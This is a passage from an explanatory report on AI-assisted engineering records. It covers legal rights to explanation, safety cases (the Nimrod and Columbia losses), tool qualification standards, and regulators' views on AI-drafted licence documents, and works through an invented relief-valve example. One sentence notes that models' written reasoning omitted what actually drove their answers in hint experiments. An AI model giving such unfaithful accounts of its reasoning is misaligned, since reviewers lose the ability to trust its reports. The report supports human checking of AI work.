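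The Court suggested one form that might be adequate, which is to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An invented scoring rule shows the difference. Suppose a company calculates

score = 40 + (monthly income in euros ÷ 100) − 15 × (missed payments),

and approves applicants who score at least 60. A customer with an income of €2,400 and one missed payment scores 40 + 24 − 15 = 49. A useful explanation would be: "You scored 49. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 64 and passed." A customer who never missed a payment now knows what to dispute. The formula contains the same information, but the customer would have to do the arithmetic, and a real formula may have hundreds of terms.

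An explanation of this kind can still mislead. The customer would also have passed with an income of €3,500. If the company mentioned only this, its explanation would be true but would draw attention away from a missed payment that may have been recorded in error. The company chooses which change to describe, so someone needs to be able to check the choice against the full calculation.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the information included trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance for every case that involves a trade secret. The customer may thus receive a short explanation while a judge has the details needed to test it.

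Article 86 of the AI Act adds a related right, which covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions that a human takes with AI assistance. For example, a rejected job applicant could ask a recruiter what part the software's summary played.

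The EU postponed some sections of the Act to December 2027, but not the one containing Article 86. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so the article may have little practical effect before then.

Neither right fixes a single form of explanation, because people differ in what they need to know. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, describes six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. An organisation decides which to put first based on the setting, the stakes, the urgency and the audience. Someone refused a loan may mainly want the reasons and a person to contact, while a patient may care more about the system's reliability.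 The organisation can give the most important explanations immediately and the others on request. It should also consider whether the audience has specialist knowledge and whether some people will need a simpler version.

### Whether one record can meet both kinds of duty

Most of these rules do not apply to the valve session, but applying them anyway shows how far a single log would go:

| Rule | Main requirement | Is the raw valve log enough? |
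|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of relevant events, kept for at least six months | Probably, if the firm keeps it |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for interpreting the logs | No, the provider has to write them |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Complete, human-readable copies and signatures with a stated meaning | Almost, but the approval has no stated meaning |
| Annex 11, clause 9 | An intelligible trail that someone regularly reviews | No |
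| GDPR, after C-203/22 | A concise explanation for the person affected | No |

No single document can meet all these requirements, because the Court did not accept a description of every step as an explanation, and a concise explanation would omit the events that Article 12 requires. But a firm could keep one full record and produce different views of it for different readers, such as the laboratory reviewer's filtered list or the customer's sentence about the missed payment. If each view points back to the entries behind it, an inspector or judge can check its accuracy. Nuclear regulators also want safety cases that their users can follow.

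A firm that keeps every record may still be unable to produce these views later. The credit company's log would contain the customer's income, the missed payment and the score of 49, but not the figure of 64, because the company never calculated it. Someone would have to run the scoring rule again with one input changed. If the company has since replaced the model and deleted the old one, it may be unable to give the explanation even with a complete log. A firm that expects to explain its decisions should therefore generate the explanation when it makes the decision, or keep a working copy of the model.

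An explanation also can't replace the record behind it. A fluent account may leave out what drove the decision, as models' written reasoning did in the hint experiments, but the Court insisted on the principles *actually* applied. Without the log, the recipient has to trust whoever wrote the explanation. Privacy law complicates keeping that log because it limits how long a firm may hold personal data, and a full log of a credit decision contains a lot of it. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum that other laws can extend or constrain.

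For the valve, the firm could borrow the Court's suggestion and report how far an input could change before the conclusion failed. Since the required area varies as 1/√M, the 830 mm² valve is large enough only if

M ≥ 44 × (780/830)² ≈ 38.9.

The memo could then state: "The chosen valve is large enough only if the gas has a molecular weight of at least 38.9. This calculation used 44." Like the stated assumptions of a formal proof, that line would show the engineer the molecular weight the result depends on, and how little room for error there is. The memo would need similar lines for the pressure, temperature and mass flow.

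## Safety cases: long files, missed hazards and the tests of a usable argument

In the UK, operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long had to keep records that make sense to the people who rely on them. They do this with safety cases, which are arguments, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. UK law began to require them from nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and other industries adopted them later, often after accidents.

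Two sources differ on whether the definition of a safety case requires it to be clear or complete. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) quotes a British defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) refers to the same standard but has "comprehensive" in place of "comprehensible". A comprehensive case covers everything, but readers may still be unable to follow it.

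### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, defines each part. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts behind the claim, including calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it should state any assumptions.

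For the invented relief valve, one chain might look like this:

| Part of the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The vessel stays within its pressure limit in the worst foreseeable upset |
| Supporting claim | The relief valve can release gas fast enough |
| Argument | The valve's area of 830 mm² exceeds the required 780 mm² |
| Assumptions | The gas data are current, and the mass flow is that of the worst upset |
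| Evidence | The sizing calculation, the valve's data sheet, the composition sheet and a study of possible upsets |

The assumption about the gas data is false because the composition sheet is out of date, but stating it at least gives a reviewer something specific to check. The main claim also requires showing that the study found the worst upset and that the valve will open when it should. The memo showed neither, and neither follows from a correct area.

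### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute. The pilots sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning XV230 exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

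*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's two-year inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reposted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005 to identify this kind of hazard. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls it "entirely outsourced" to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. But according to the Review's summary, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out only the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence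 technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the MOD team had not read them carefully. That team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

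It is tempting to conclude that the file was too long and that a shorter one would have saved the aircraft. The history of H73 supports only part of this:

| What went wrong | Would a shorter, clearer file have helped? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems did not properly assess H73 | No |
| The people signing off did not see that H73 was still open | Probably, if the first page had listed the open hazards |
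| BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards were open | Only if someone else had prescribed what the first page had to contain |
| The MOD team rated H73 "Tolerable" | No, because the judgement itself was wrong |
| Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway" | No, and a short file might have made the assumption sound more convincing |

The safety case was therefore both bulky and wrong. Like the valve log, it contained a reason to withhold approval that the approvers did not find. The valve engineer had only 11 minutes and no index, whereas the organisations behind the Nimrod had years and a contractual or official duty to read the reports. Haddon-Cave concludes that the accident would have been prevented by a safety case prepared with proper skill and care, which is a stronger requirement than readability.

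### What the Review asked of safety cases

The Review lists twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases, several of which affect readers directly. Consultants produced long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly to give them what Haddon-Cave calls a "thud factor". The language was obscure. The safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so even a patient reader could not tell which hazards mattered most.

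The complete Nimrod safety case was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, and very few people at the fleet's base at RAF Kinloss knew that it existed. This also made the content worse, because nobody had asked the crews and maintainers how they actually flew and repaired the aircraft.

Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints years earlier, during the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness said that safety auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. Cullen thought a safety case did not need to set out every risk assessment in detail, as long as it named the methods and told readers where to find the rest.

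Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", because people who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is. Researchers at the University of York had similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", which prompts readers to ask which risks and how. Risk Cases were to follow six principles, abbreviated SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" means the organisation that runs the equipment prepares the case itself, with a major role for its operators and maintainers.

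"Document-lite" is the most debatable of the six principles. MOD guidance gives good reasons for writing things down: staff leave, large organisations forget why they made decisions, and courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. A firm that kept only a brief Risk Case might be unable to explain ten years later why it had accepted a hazard. Cullen's approach avoids most of this conflict, because a short document can point to a large archive. None of the six principles tests whether the analysis is right, so a succinct, home-grown Risk Case could also have rated H73 "Tolerable".

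### Kelly's traps and the appeal of diagrams

Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that describes seven traps. Kelly calls the document-centric view the biggest, because it treats a finished document as the goal instead of a convincing argument. In an "apologetic" safety case, the team explains away a known defect because redesign would be too expensive. An "approximation to the truth" might state that the team has dealt acceptably with every hazard, then refer the reader to a hazard log that shows a more complicated picture. Some cases follow a routine format and list details without making an argument, while others sit unused on a shelf. Organisations also tend to have people who can build a safety case but too few who can challenge one. The UK Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, now has a chapter on such pitfalls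 that draws on both Nimrod and Kelly's article.

Kelly's remaining trap, the "illusion of pictures", applies to goal structuring notation, a method Kelly helped to develop. The notation, created at York in the 1990s, presents a safety argument as a tree. The top box contains the main claim, or goal. Lower boxes divide it into smaller goals and explain the reasoning, and the lowest ones point to evidence. The notation builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic and on the diagrams software engineers used at the time.

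The tree addresses a problem described in *Safety Case Development*. The volume of low-level evidence for a large system can obscure the high-level argument, and a document read from beginning to end is a poor way to show how the parts of an argument relate. In a tree for the valve, the box for "the gas data are current" would have nothing beneath it, so a reviewer could see the gap without reading any of the 400 steps.

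But a large tree diagram can also impress people who have not checked it. Kelly warns that complex, coloured, hyperlinked diagrams "dazzle" both authors and readers, and that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams yards long and warns of a "false comfort in complexity". The notation can also become self-fulfilling, because an author who starts from the goal "the system is safe" will look for evidence to support it.

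Simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a claim depends on all 200 boxes in a diagram being sound, and each box independently has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Both separate lines of evidence and extra boxes in a single chain make the diagram look more thorough, but the former raise the chance that the claim is well supported and the latter lower it.

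Kelly and Haddon-Cave based their concern on professional experience rather than experiments, but it fits the finding that students accepted more wrong AI answers when coloured highlights linked the answers to their sources. The same concern applies equally to graphs that link an AI agent's claims to its evidence.

### Complete and usable: the nuclear regulator's tests

ONR's guide lists nine qualities a safety case should have, including being "complete" and "usable". It combines two older guides and, apart from a new passage on AI, does not fundamentally change their standards.

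These two demands conflict less than they seem to, because ONR means something different by "complete" than people do when they describe a log. A complete safety case covers every activity, mode of operation, fault and hazard, along with the measures that control them. It need not record every event from its preparation. The valve log could include all 400 steps and still fail ONR's test if nobody had considered a particular upset. A thirty-page case could pass if it dealt with every hazard and showed where to find the calculations.

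A usable case is accessible to all its users and understandable by them. For a nuclear site, these include operators and maintainers, managers who make decisions, and the engineers who keep the case up to date. ONR lists five typical symptoms of trouble, which are easy to look for in the valve record:

| Symptom of an unusable case | The valve record |
|---|---|
| Highly technical language that users do not understand | Tool calls and file paths, which mean little to many engineers |
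| Too much detail in the main document | No, the memo is short |
| Claims and arguments that are hard to follow | The memo gives 780 mm² without the reasoning behind it |
| A trail to the evidence that is hard to understand, ambiguous or inconsistent | Two composition sheets give different molecular weights |
| Excessive complexity, or separate documents that do not work together | 60 files and no guide to them |

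The short memo avoids only one of these problems. In ONR's example of a typical structure, the top-level safety report makes sense on its own and directs readers to the more detailed documents. The valve memo makes sense on its own but doesn't refer readers to any other documents. ONR also expects operators to identify and archive superseded documents. If the firm had done this with the old composition sheet, the agent might not have opened it at step 37.

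The guide does not prescribe a form for safety cases. Inspectors should concentrate on whether a logical argument supported by evidence demonstrates safety, and should not insist on any particular notation. A small modification can therefore have a small safety case. This flexibility also leaves much to an inspector's judgement, because ONR sets no reading time or pass mark for usability. The guide mentions the lack of a "usability test" as one possible cause of unintelligible language but does not describe such a test. An operator could devise one by timing how long a maintainer takes to find, say, a vessel's pressure limit and the reason for it.

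### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice in six UK industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They found that the industries had adopted safety cases because it seemed sensible to make the reasoning about safety explicit. No empirical evidence showed that regulation based on safety cases worked better than regulation without them. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, and civil aviation has extremely low accident rates. A 2006 review of the UK's rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents.

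Safety cases are also hard to review. In the petrochemical industry, reports often run to several hundred pages because operators must show that they have reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators may not have enough qualified people to examine them. In aviation, Sujan and colleagues found that readers usually need a good understanding of the system's design, which is hard to convey in the report alone. Researchers had also put more work into methods for building safety cases than for reviewing them.

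Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, agree that the evidence is weak but do not conclude that safety cases fail. Hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it, because the effects are hard to measure. As a hypothetical example, suppose each plant has a major accident once in 10,000 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. If researchers followed 1,000 plants with safety cases and 1,000 without for ten years, they could expect half an accident in the first group and one in the second. Chance would easily hide the difference. Companies also rarely publish their safety cases or allow researchers to compare methods on real projects.

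Habli and colleagues are at York, where much of the theory originated, so their criticism comes from within the safety-case tradition. They want researchers to work out how a safety case is supposed to improve safety and then test the intermediate steps. In their example, engineers would justify the same kind of aircraft software with a structured safety case, a table of hazards or the documents that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would examine whether the engineers came to understand the software's dangers better, then count safety events over five years.

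They expect the answer to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might add little for ordinary wheel-braking software but might prevent accidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. They also suggest that very formal notation could do harm if it made the argument harder to discuss. Habli and colleagues take seriously the objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what supports one's view. The Nimrod safety case fits that objection, but one failure cannot show how often safety cases prevent accidents, which usually goes unreported.

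### A safety case on a poster

Forbes's *Safety Case on a Page* describes how Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) developed safety-case posters with an operations team. AWE used the "bow-tie" diagram because front-line workers and other staff judged it the easiest to understand.

A bow-tie diagram has a hazardous event at its centre. The left side shows possible causes and the controls that should stop each one, and the right side shows possible consequences and the controls that limit them. For the valve's vessel, the centre might be a burst. The left side might show a cooling failure, with the relief valve between it and the burst, and the right side might show a gas alarm, then injury to people nearby. AWE's posters also have the version number of the safety case they come from, the signature of the person in charge of the process, and photographs that show where the main controls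 are.

AWE has produced more than 100 of these posters. While making them, staff found problems in the full safety cases. One or two pieces of equipment that supported safety were missing, and people probably would not use some of the planned responses during the faults they were meant for. Forbes reports better understanding among operators, but this is based on feedback, not on a test comparing people with and without the poster.

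Forbes says explicitly that the poster does not replace the safety case. An operator could learn from a poster that the vessel depends on its relief valve and that nobody should isolate the valve during operation, but an engineer checking the design could not learn from it that the valve is too small. The bow-tie shows only that a control exists, and the valve's size is in the underlying documents.

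### The Columbia slides

A summary can also cause harm by emphasizing the wrong fact. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers assessed the possible damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results to managers on slides. On February 1, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

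The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised one of these slides in its 2003 report, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information. The slide's title suggested that predictions based on test data would overstate the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. But the last lines, in smaller type, gave the volume of the foam that hit the wing as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The tests were a poor basis for reassurance because the foam was about 640 times as large as the test pieces. The Board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It also objected to NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers.

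Like the valve log, the slide contained the crucial fact, although it was only one page long. A better title, "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested", would have taken no more space. The slide's brevity was still part of the problem, because a technical paper would have had room to explain what the difference in size meant for the prediction. The slide was not the only cause, as the Board also found serious faults in how managers handled the engineers' concerns and their requests for images of the wing.

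Haddon-Cave lists "PowerPoint engineering" among twelve parallels between the organisations behind Columbia and Nimrod. The Review recommended discouraging such presentations because they lead people to watch when they should be thinking. At the Nimrod sign-off, a long file and a short presentation were more dangerous together than separately. The file's existence suggested that someone had done the detailed work, and the presentation let the people in the room approve the file without opening it.

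ONR's guide covers this under "balanced", another of its nine qualities, which requires a safety case to identify its potential weaknesses clearly. The valve memo needed only one more sentence: "Nobody has checked whether the composition sheet used in this calculation is current." The memo would still have fitted on a page, and the engineer would have known what to look up before approving it.

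## Evidence packs for engineering work done with AI

An evidence pack is a short set of documents that accompanies a piece of work. It contains the claims, the inputs and checks behind them, the open problems, and an index to the full record. If the valve memo had included a note that nobody had checked the composition sheet, the engineer would have known what information to look up. An evidence pack should also contain that information.

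The main standards for safety-related software are DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and ISO 26262 for cars. None of them defines "evidence pack", but they require documents with similar purposes. Under DO-178C, a developer writes a Software Accomplishment Summary, which explains how the software complies and lists known unresolved problems, and a Software Configuration Index, which identifies the exact version of each part. ISO 26262 requires a safety case that draws on documents from the whole development. A firm can adapt these practices to assemble a pack for AI-assisted work, but it first has to decide how much of the AI's output people need to check.

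### When a tool's output needs checking

Engineers have relied on software tools for decades. Under all three standards, the less anyone checks a tool's output, the more evidence the firm needs that the tool works.

DO-178C requires tool qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step in the standard and nobody verifies its output. Rapita Systems, which sells aviation testing tools, applies this to verification tools: a firm that doesn't plan to review their output manually has to qualify them. A companion document, DO-330, sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they apply as follows:

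| Use of the tool | What a tool error could do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that goes into the aircraft | Introduce a fault | TQL-1 |
| Checking the software, with the result also used to justify skipping some other step | Miss a fault that nobody else will look for | TQL-4 |
| Checking the software, replacing only that check | Miss a fault | TQL-5 |

A language model needs no qualification if it writes code that engineers verify as they would a colleague's, but it does need qualification if its review replaces theirs. According to Rapita Systems, testing at TQL-1 approaches the rigour that DO-178C demands of the most critical aircraft software. A general-purpose language model could hardly pass, because nobody has written down what it should do for every input. Qualifying a model for a narrow checking task at TQL-5 is more plausible, since the firm mainly has to show that the model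 does that task reliably in the firm's own setting.

The variation in a model's answers is a smaller obstacle than it seems. DO-178B, the previous edition, allowed firms to qualify only deterministic tools, those that give the same output for the same input. But in 2003 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called a strict reading of this too restrictive and said a tool could count as deterministic if every possible variation of its output was correct. By that test, a model may word a memo differently each time, but it may not report 780 mm² one day and 862 mm² another for the same gas.

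*DO-178C Traceability*, a software developer's blog post, asks whether a probabilistic system can produce the evidence that a deterministic process requires. Such a system often can, if the firm freezes the output before checking it. The valve agent might write a different sizing script on another run, but the reviewer checks the saved script, which returns the same number every time. A later version of the model doesn't affect that check. Differences between runs and model versions matter when a firm wants to rely on the model's past performance instead of checking its output.

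The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as plain text editors, contribute nothing to the running software. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running software. A language model is a T1 tool when it tidies meeting notes, T2 when it reviews test results and T3 when it writes code. For T3 tools, the firm needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, failing that, measures to control the effects of its faults.

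IEC 61508 also requires firms to qualify each new version of a tool. They can reuse evidence from an earlier version if the new one is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. A compiler's maker can list what changed between versions, but further training can alter answers that a language model's developer did not mean to change, so the old evidence is much weaker. A firm that uses a hosted model may not know that it has changed.

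ISO 26262 asks two questions. Could an error in the tool introduce a fault into the product or hide one? If so, how likely is it that another step will catch the error? The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that another step will catch it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

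Only tools at tool confidence levels TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains that the standard requires a risk assessment for each tool, not qualification of every tool. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* warns that a TCL1 rating does not justify trusting the tool, because people must then verify everything it produces. The consultancy LHP advises firms to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool and work out its level before assuming TCL1.

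The level therefore depends on the firm's checks as much as on the model. None of these standards covers a valve calculation, but the same reasoning applies. The agent would be at TCL3 if the only check were an 11-minute reading of the memo, but might be at TCL1 if another engineer independently looked up every input and repeated the calculation.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025) use language models to write C++ code for an adaptive cruise control system, then check the code with automated analysis, tests and simulation. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* compares six models on four safety-related programming tasks and lists their most frequent faults, so that human reviewers know what to look for.

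Checks like these work less well in the early stages of a project. Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* presents a method that uses language models to help engineers analyse situations in which a car could be dangerous. Later tests can catch a coding fault, but if the analysis omits a dangerous situation, nobody will write a test for it. Human checking therefore matters most during this analysis, even though a list of hazards looks less technical than code.

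### Traceability and configuration baselines

Traceability means a reviewer can follow links from each requirement to the design that meets it and the test that checks the design, and back again. Qt Group's *Aviation and aerospace solutions* says the evidence for a typical DO-178C objective must form an unbroken chain connecting a requirement, a test of it, a record that the test ran and a measurement showing that the test reached the relevant code.

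For the valve, the requirement is to keep the vessel within its pressure limit in the worst upset, the design is a valve with an area of 830 mm², and the check is the sizing calculation. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has checked, and backwards to find parts that nobody asked for, such as an extra function that an AI agent added to a program.

Keeping these links up to date takes a lot of work, and AI could help. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) attributes the difficulty of tracing data across aviation regulations largely to manual effort and proposes a framework that uses language models. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) uses fine-tuned models to write both high-level requirements and the more detailed ones below them. This could save time, but if one model writes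 a requirement, the design and the test, all three may contain the same misunderstanding even though every link is present and every test passes.

Links also need version numbers. A configuration baseline is an approved list of the exact versions a piece of work refers to, and people may change the list only through a formal procedure. When the engineering department issues a new composition sheet, it can use the baseline and the links to find every calculation that used the old one.

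The timing of the baseline matters. If the firm had drawn it up after the valve session from the files the agent had used, the baseline would have listed the old sheet, and the calculation, memo and baseline would all have agreed. If the firm had instead taken the baseline from its document register before the session and given the agent only those files, the agent could not have opened the old sheet at step 37.

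The baseline should also include the tools. For each T2 or T3 tool, IEC 61508 requires a record of the version, the items the firm used it on and how the firm used it, including options and scripts. For an AI agent, this would mean recording the model version, the instructions and the tools the agent could call.

### What regulators have said about AI-assisted engineering

Most AI regulation in engineering concerns AI inside a product or plant. For example, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) examines two proposals to use machine learning to interpret images in nuclear installations. A fault in such a system could appear at any time during operation. When AI helps with a design or a safety case, its mistakes end up in a document and may stay there for years after people stop using the model.

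The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, addressed this second use in its June 2026 guide to safety cases. ONR expects operators to disclose where and how they have used AI in preparing a safety case, including safety-significant uses in drafting text, compiling arguments and analysing safety. The operator must also oversee the work well enough to be sure that AI-generated material suits its purpose. ONR describes these as initial expectations, pending a revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, the framework that inspectors use to judge safety cases.

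The guide's "where and how" requirement demands more than a general disclosure. In its July consultation on the revised Safety Assessment Principles, ONR (2026) said that AI had improved the drafting, with human oversight, but did not name the model, the passages or the checks. The principles, which ONR aims to finalise in December 2026, are not a safety case, so the requirement doesn't apply to them. But an inspector who read the same statement in a safety case would not know which arguments to examine more closely.

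In another part of the guide, which may affect AI drafting more, ONR expects the people responsible for a safety case to understand it, including its assumptions and limits, and to be able to act on work that others produced. An operator whose staff could not explain an AI-written argument would not meet this expectation, even if it had disclosed every prompt. ONR also wants shorter documents. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says that safety cases should return to their original purpose as practical tools for running a plant. Language models make long documents quick to produce, so an operator could easily use them to make safety cases longer and less practical.

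Other UK bodies are at an earlier stage. In its 2026 action plan, *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail*, the Office of Rail and Road promised to clarify by the end of September the safety risks and its expectations for AI use. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body, has proposed guidance on generative AI for technical documents, modelling and safety case support.

In aviation and the car industry, much of the advice on AI-assisted engineering comes from researchers, consultants and tool suppliers, who apply the existing rules for tools. *Culture Clashes* (2026) surveys possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. It acknowledges the gains in efficiency but warns that the results may not meet the strict quality requirements. According to LDRA's *DO-330*, the DO-330 document itself states that other fields, including cars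 and space, may use it.

### Licence applications drafted by AI

The United States has gone furthest in using AI for nuclear paperwork. A May 2025 executive order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025) reports that national laboratories then began working with technology companies on AI tools to help designs through licensing.

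Department of Energy (2026) describes a test of Gordian, a system made by Everstar. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into sections of an NRC licence application. It generated 208 pages in one day, a task that usually takes a team four to six weeks, and identified information missing from the source. An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and gaps, and found that it showed quality, rigour and depth.

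The result is impressive but limited. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document covered one chapter of an application, and the expert reviewer compared it to a "Revision 0 document", a first issue. The Department of Energy promotes the technology and ran the test with the technology's maker. The department does not say how many errors there were or how long the review took.

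How much time the AI saves depends on how long the review takes. At ten minutes per page, one expert could check 208 pages in about 35 hours, less than a working week. At an hour per page, it would take 26 working days, about as long as a team normally needs to write the document. Human drafts need review too, so a fair comparison includes both writing and checking time for each method.

People who use these tools agree that experts have to check the output. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory estimates that AI gets a user 70% to 90% of the way, and says the expert is ultimately responsible. He also says faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, as saying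 that staff always validate what AI produces. However, drafts don't mark which parts still need work. If 10% of the 208 pages had mistakes, the expert would have to read all 208 to find the roughly 21 that needed correcting.

AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) makes the case against AI drafting. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Licensing documents exist so that the people responsible for a plant's risks will understand and control them. Writing the documents is part of how they reach that understanding.
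2. A language model can write convincing text with subtle errors or omissions.
3. Reviewers tend to trust automated output, so they may miss these errors even if they are experts.
4. Reviewing the text carefully enough to overcome this tendency would probably take longer than writing it.

The AI Now Institute also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman at NASA, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable safety arguments and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it. They warned that the change in the supervisors' role might "set the human up to fail". The institute's separate proposal, *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in permitting.

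The evidence for the second and fourth steps is dated because current models are far more capable than those tested. That evidence includes a test in which GPT-4o answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19%. The third step has held up better, since people reviewing AI work in recent experiments missed many errors. Better models may make reviewers miss more, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking.

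The first step doesn't depend on how accurate the models are, but it applies more to some tasks than others. In the Gordian test, people had presumably worked out the reactor's hazards when they prepared the original safety analysis, and the AI mostly rearranged their work for a different regulator. A ban would stop this kind of use along with much riskier ones. If an AI wrote the original analysis, the owners could get it approved without having thought through the hazards. ONR requires disclosure of where and how AI was used, which at least lets an inspector tell these cases apart and question the staff accordingly.

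Someone has to keep the necessary records, though. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* points out that the nuclear industry invented strict accounting for nuclear materials but has nothing similar for the AI that writes its applications.

### A pack for the relief valve

Suppose the firm requires an evidence pack before anyone approves the valve memo. The agent does the same work as before and makes the same mistake at step 37. A second engineer then prepares a pack of six items.

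**1. Claims and limits.** This page comes first, though the engineer finishes it last:

| Claim in the agent's memo | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| The required area is 780 mm² | False: 862 mm² with current data |
| The chosen valve, at 830 mm², is large enough | False: about 4% too small |
| The pressure loss in the inlet pipe is within its limit | Open |

Below the table, the engineer states the conditions under which the results hold, including the upset considered, and recommends against approval.

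**2. Inputs and their revision status.** The revision letters here are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Input | Source used | Current in the register | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight: 44 | Composition sheet, revision B | Revision C, which gives 36 | **Superseded** |
| Mass flow and temperature | Upset study, revision A | Revision A | Current |
| Pressure limit | Vessel data sheet, revision D | Revision D | Current |
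| Valve area: 830 mm² | Valve data sheet, revision A | Revision A | Current |

**3. Independent recalculation.** The second engineer takes every input from the register, without looking at the agent's figures, and gets 862 mm².

**4. What the AI did and what people checked.**

| Task | Who did it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the source documents | AI agent | Second engineer, against the register |
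| Writing and running the sizing script | AI agent | Second engineer, by separate calculation |
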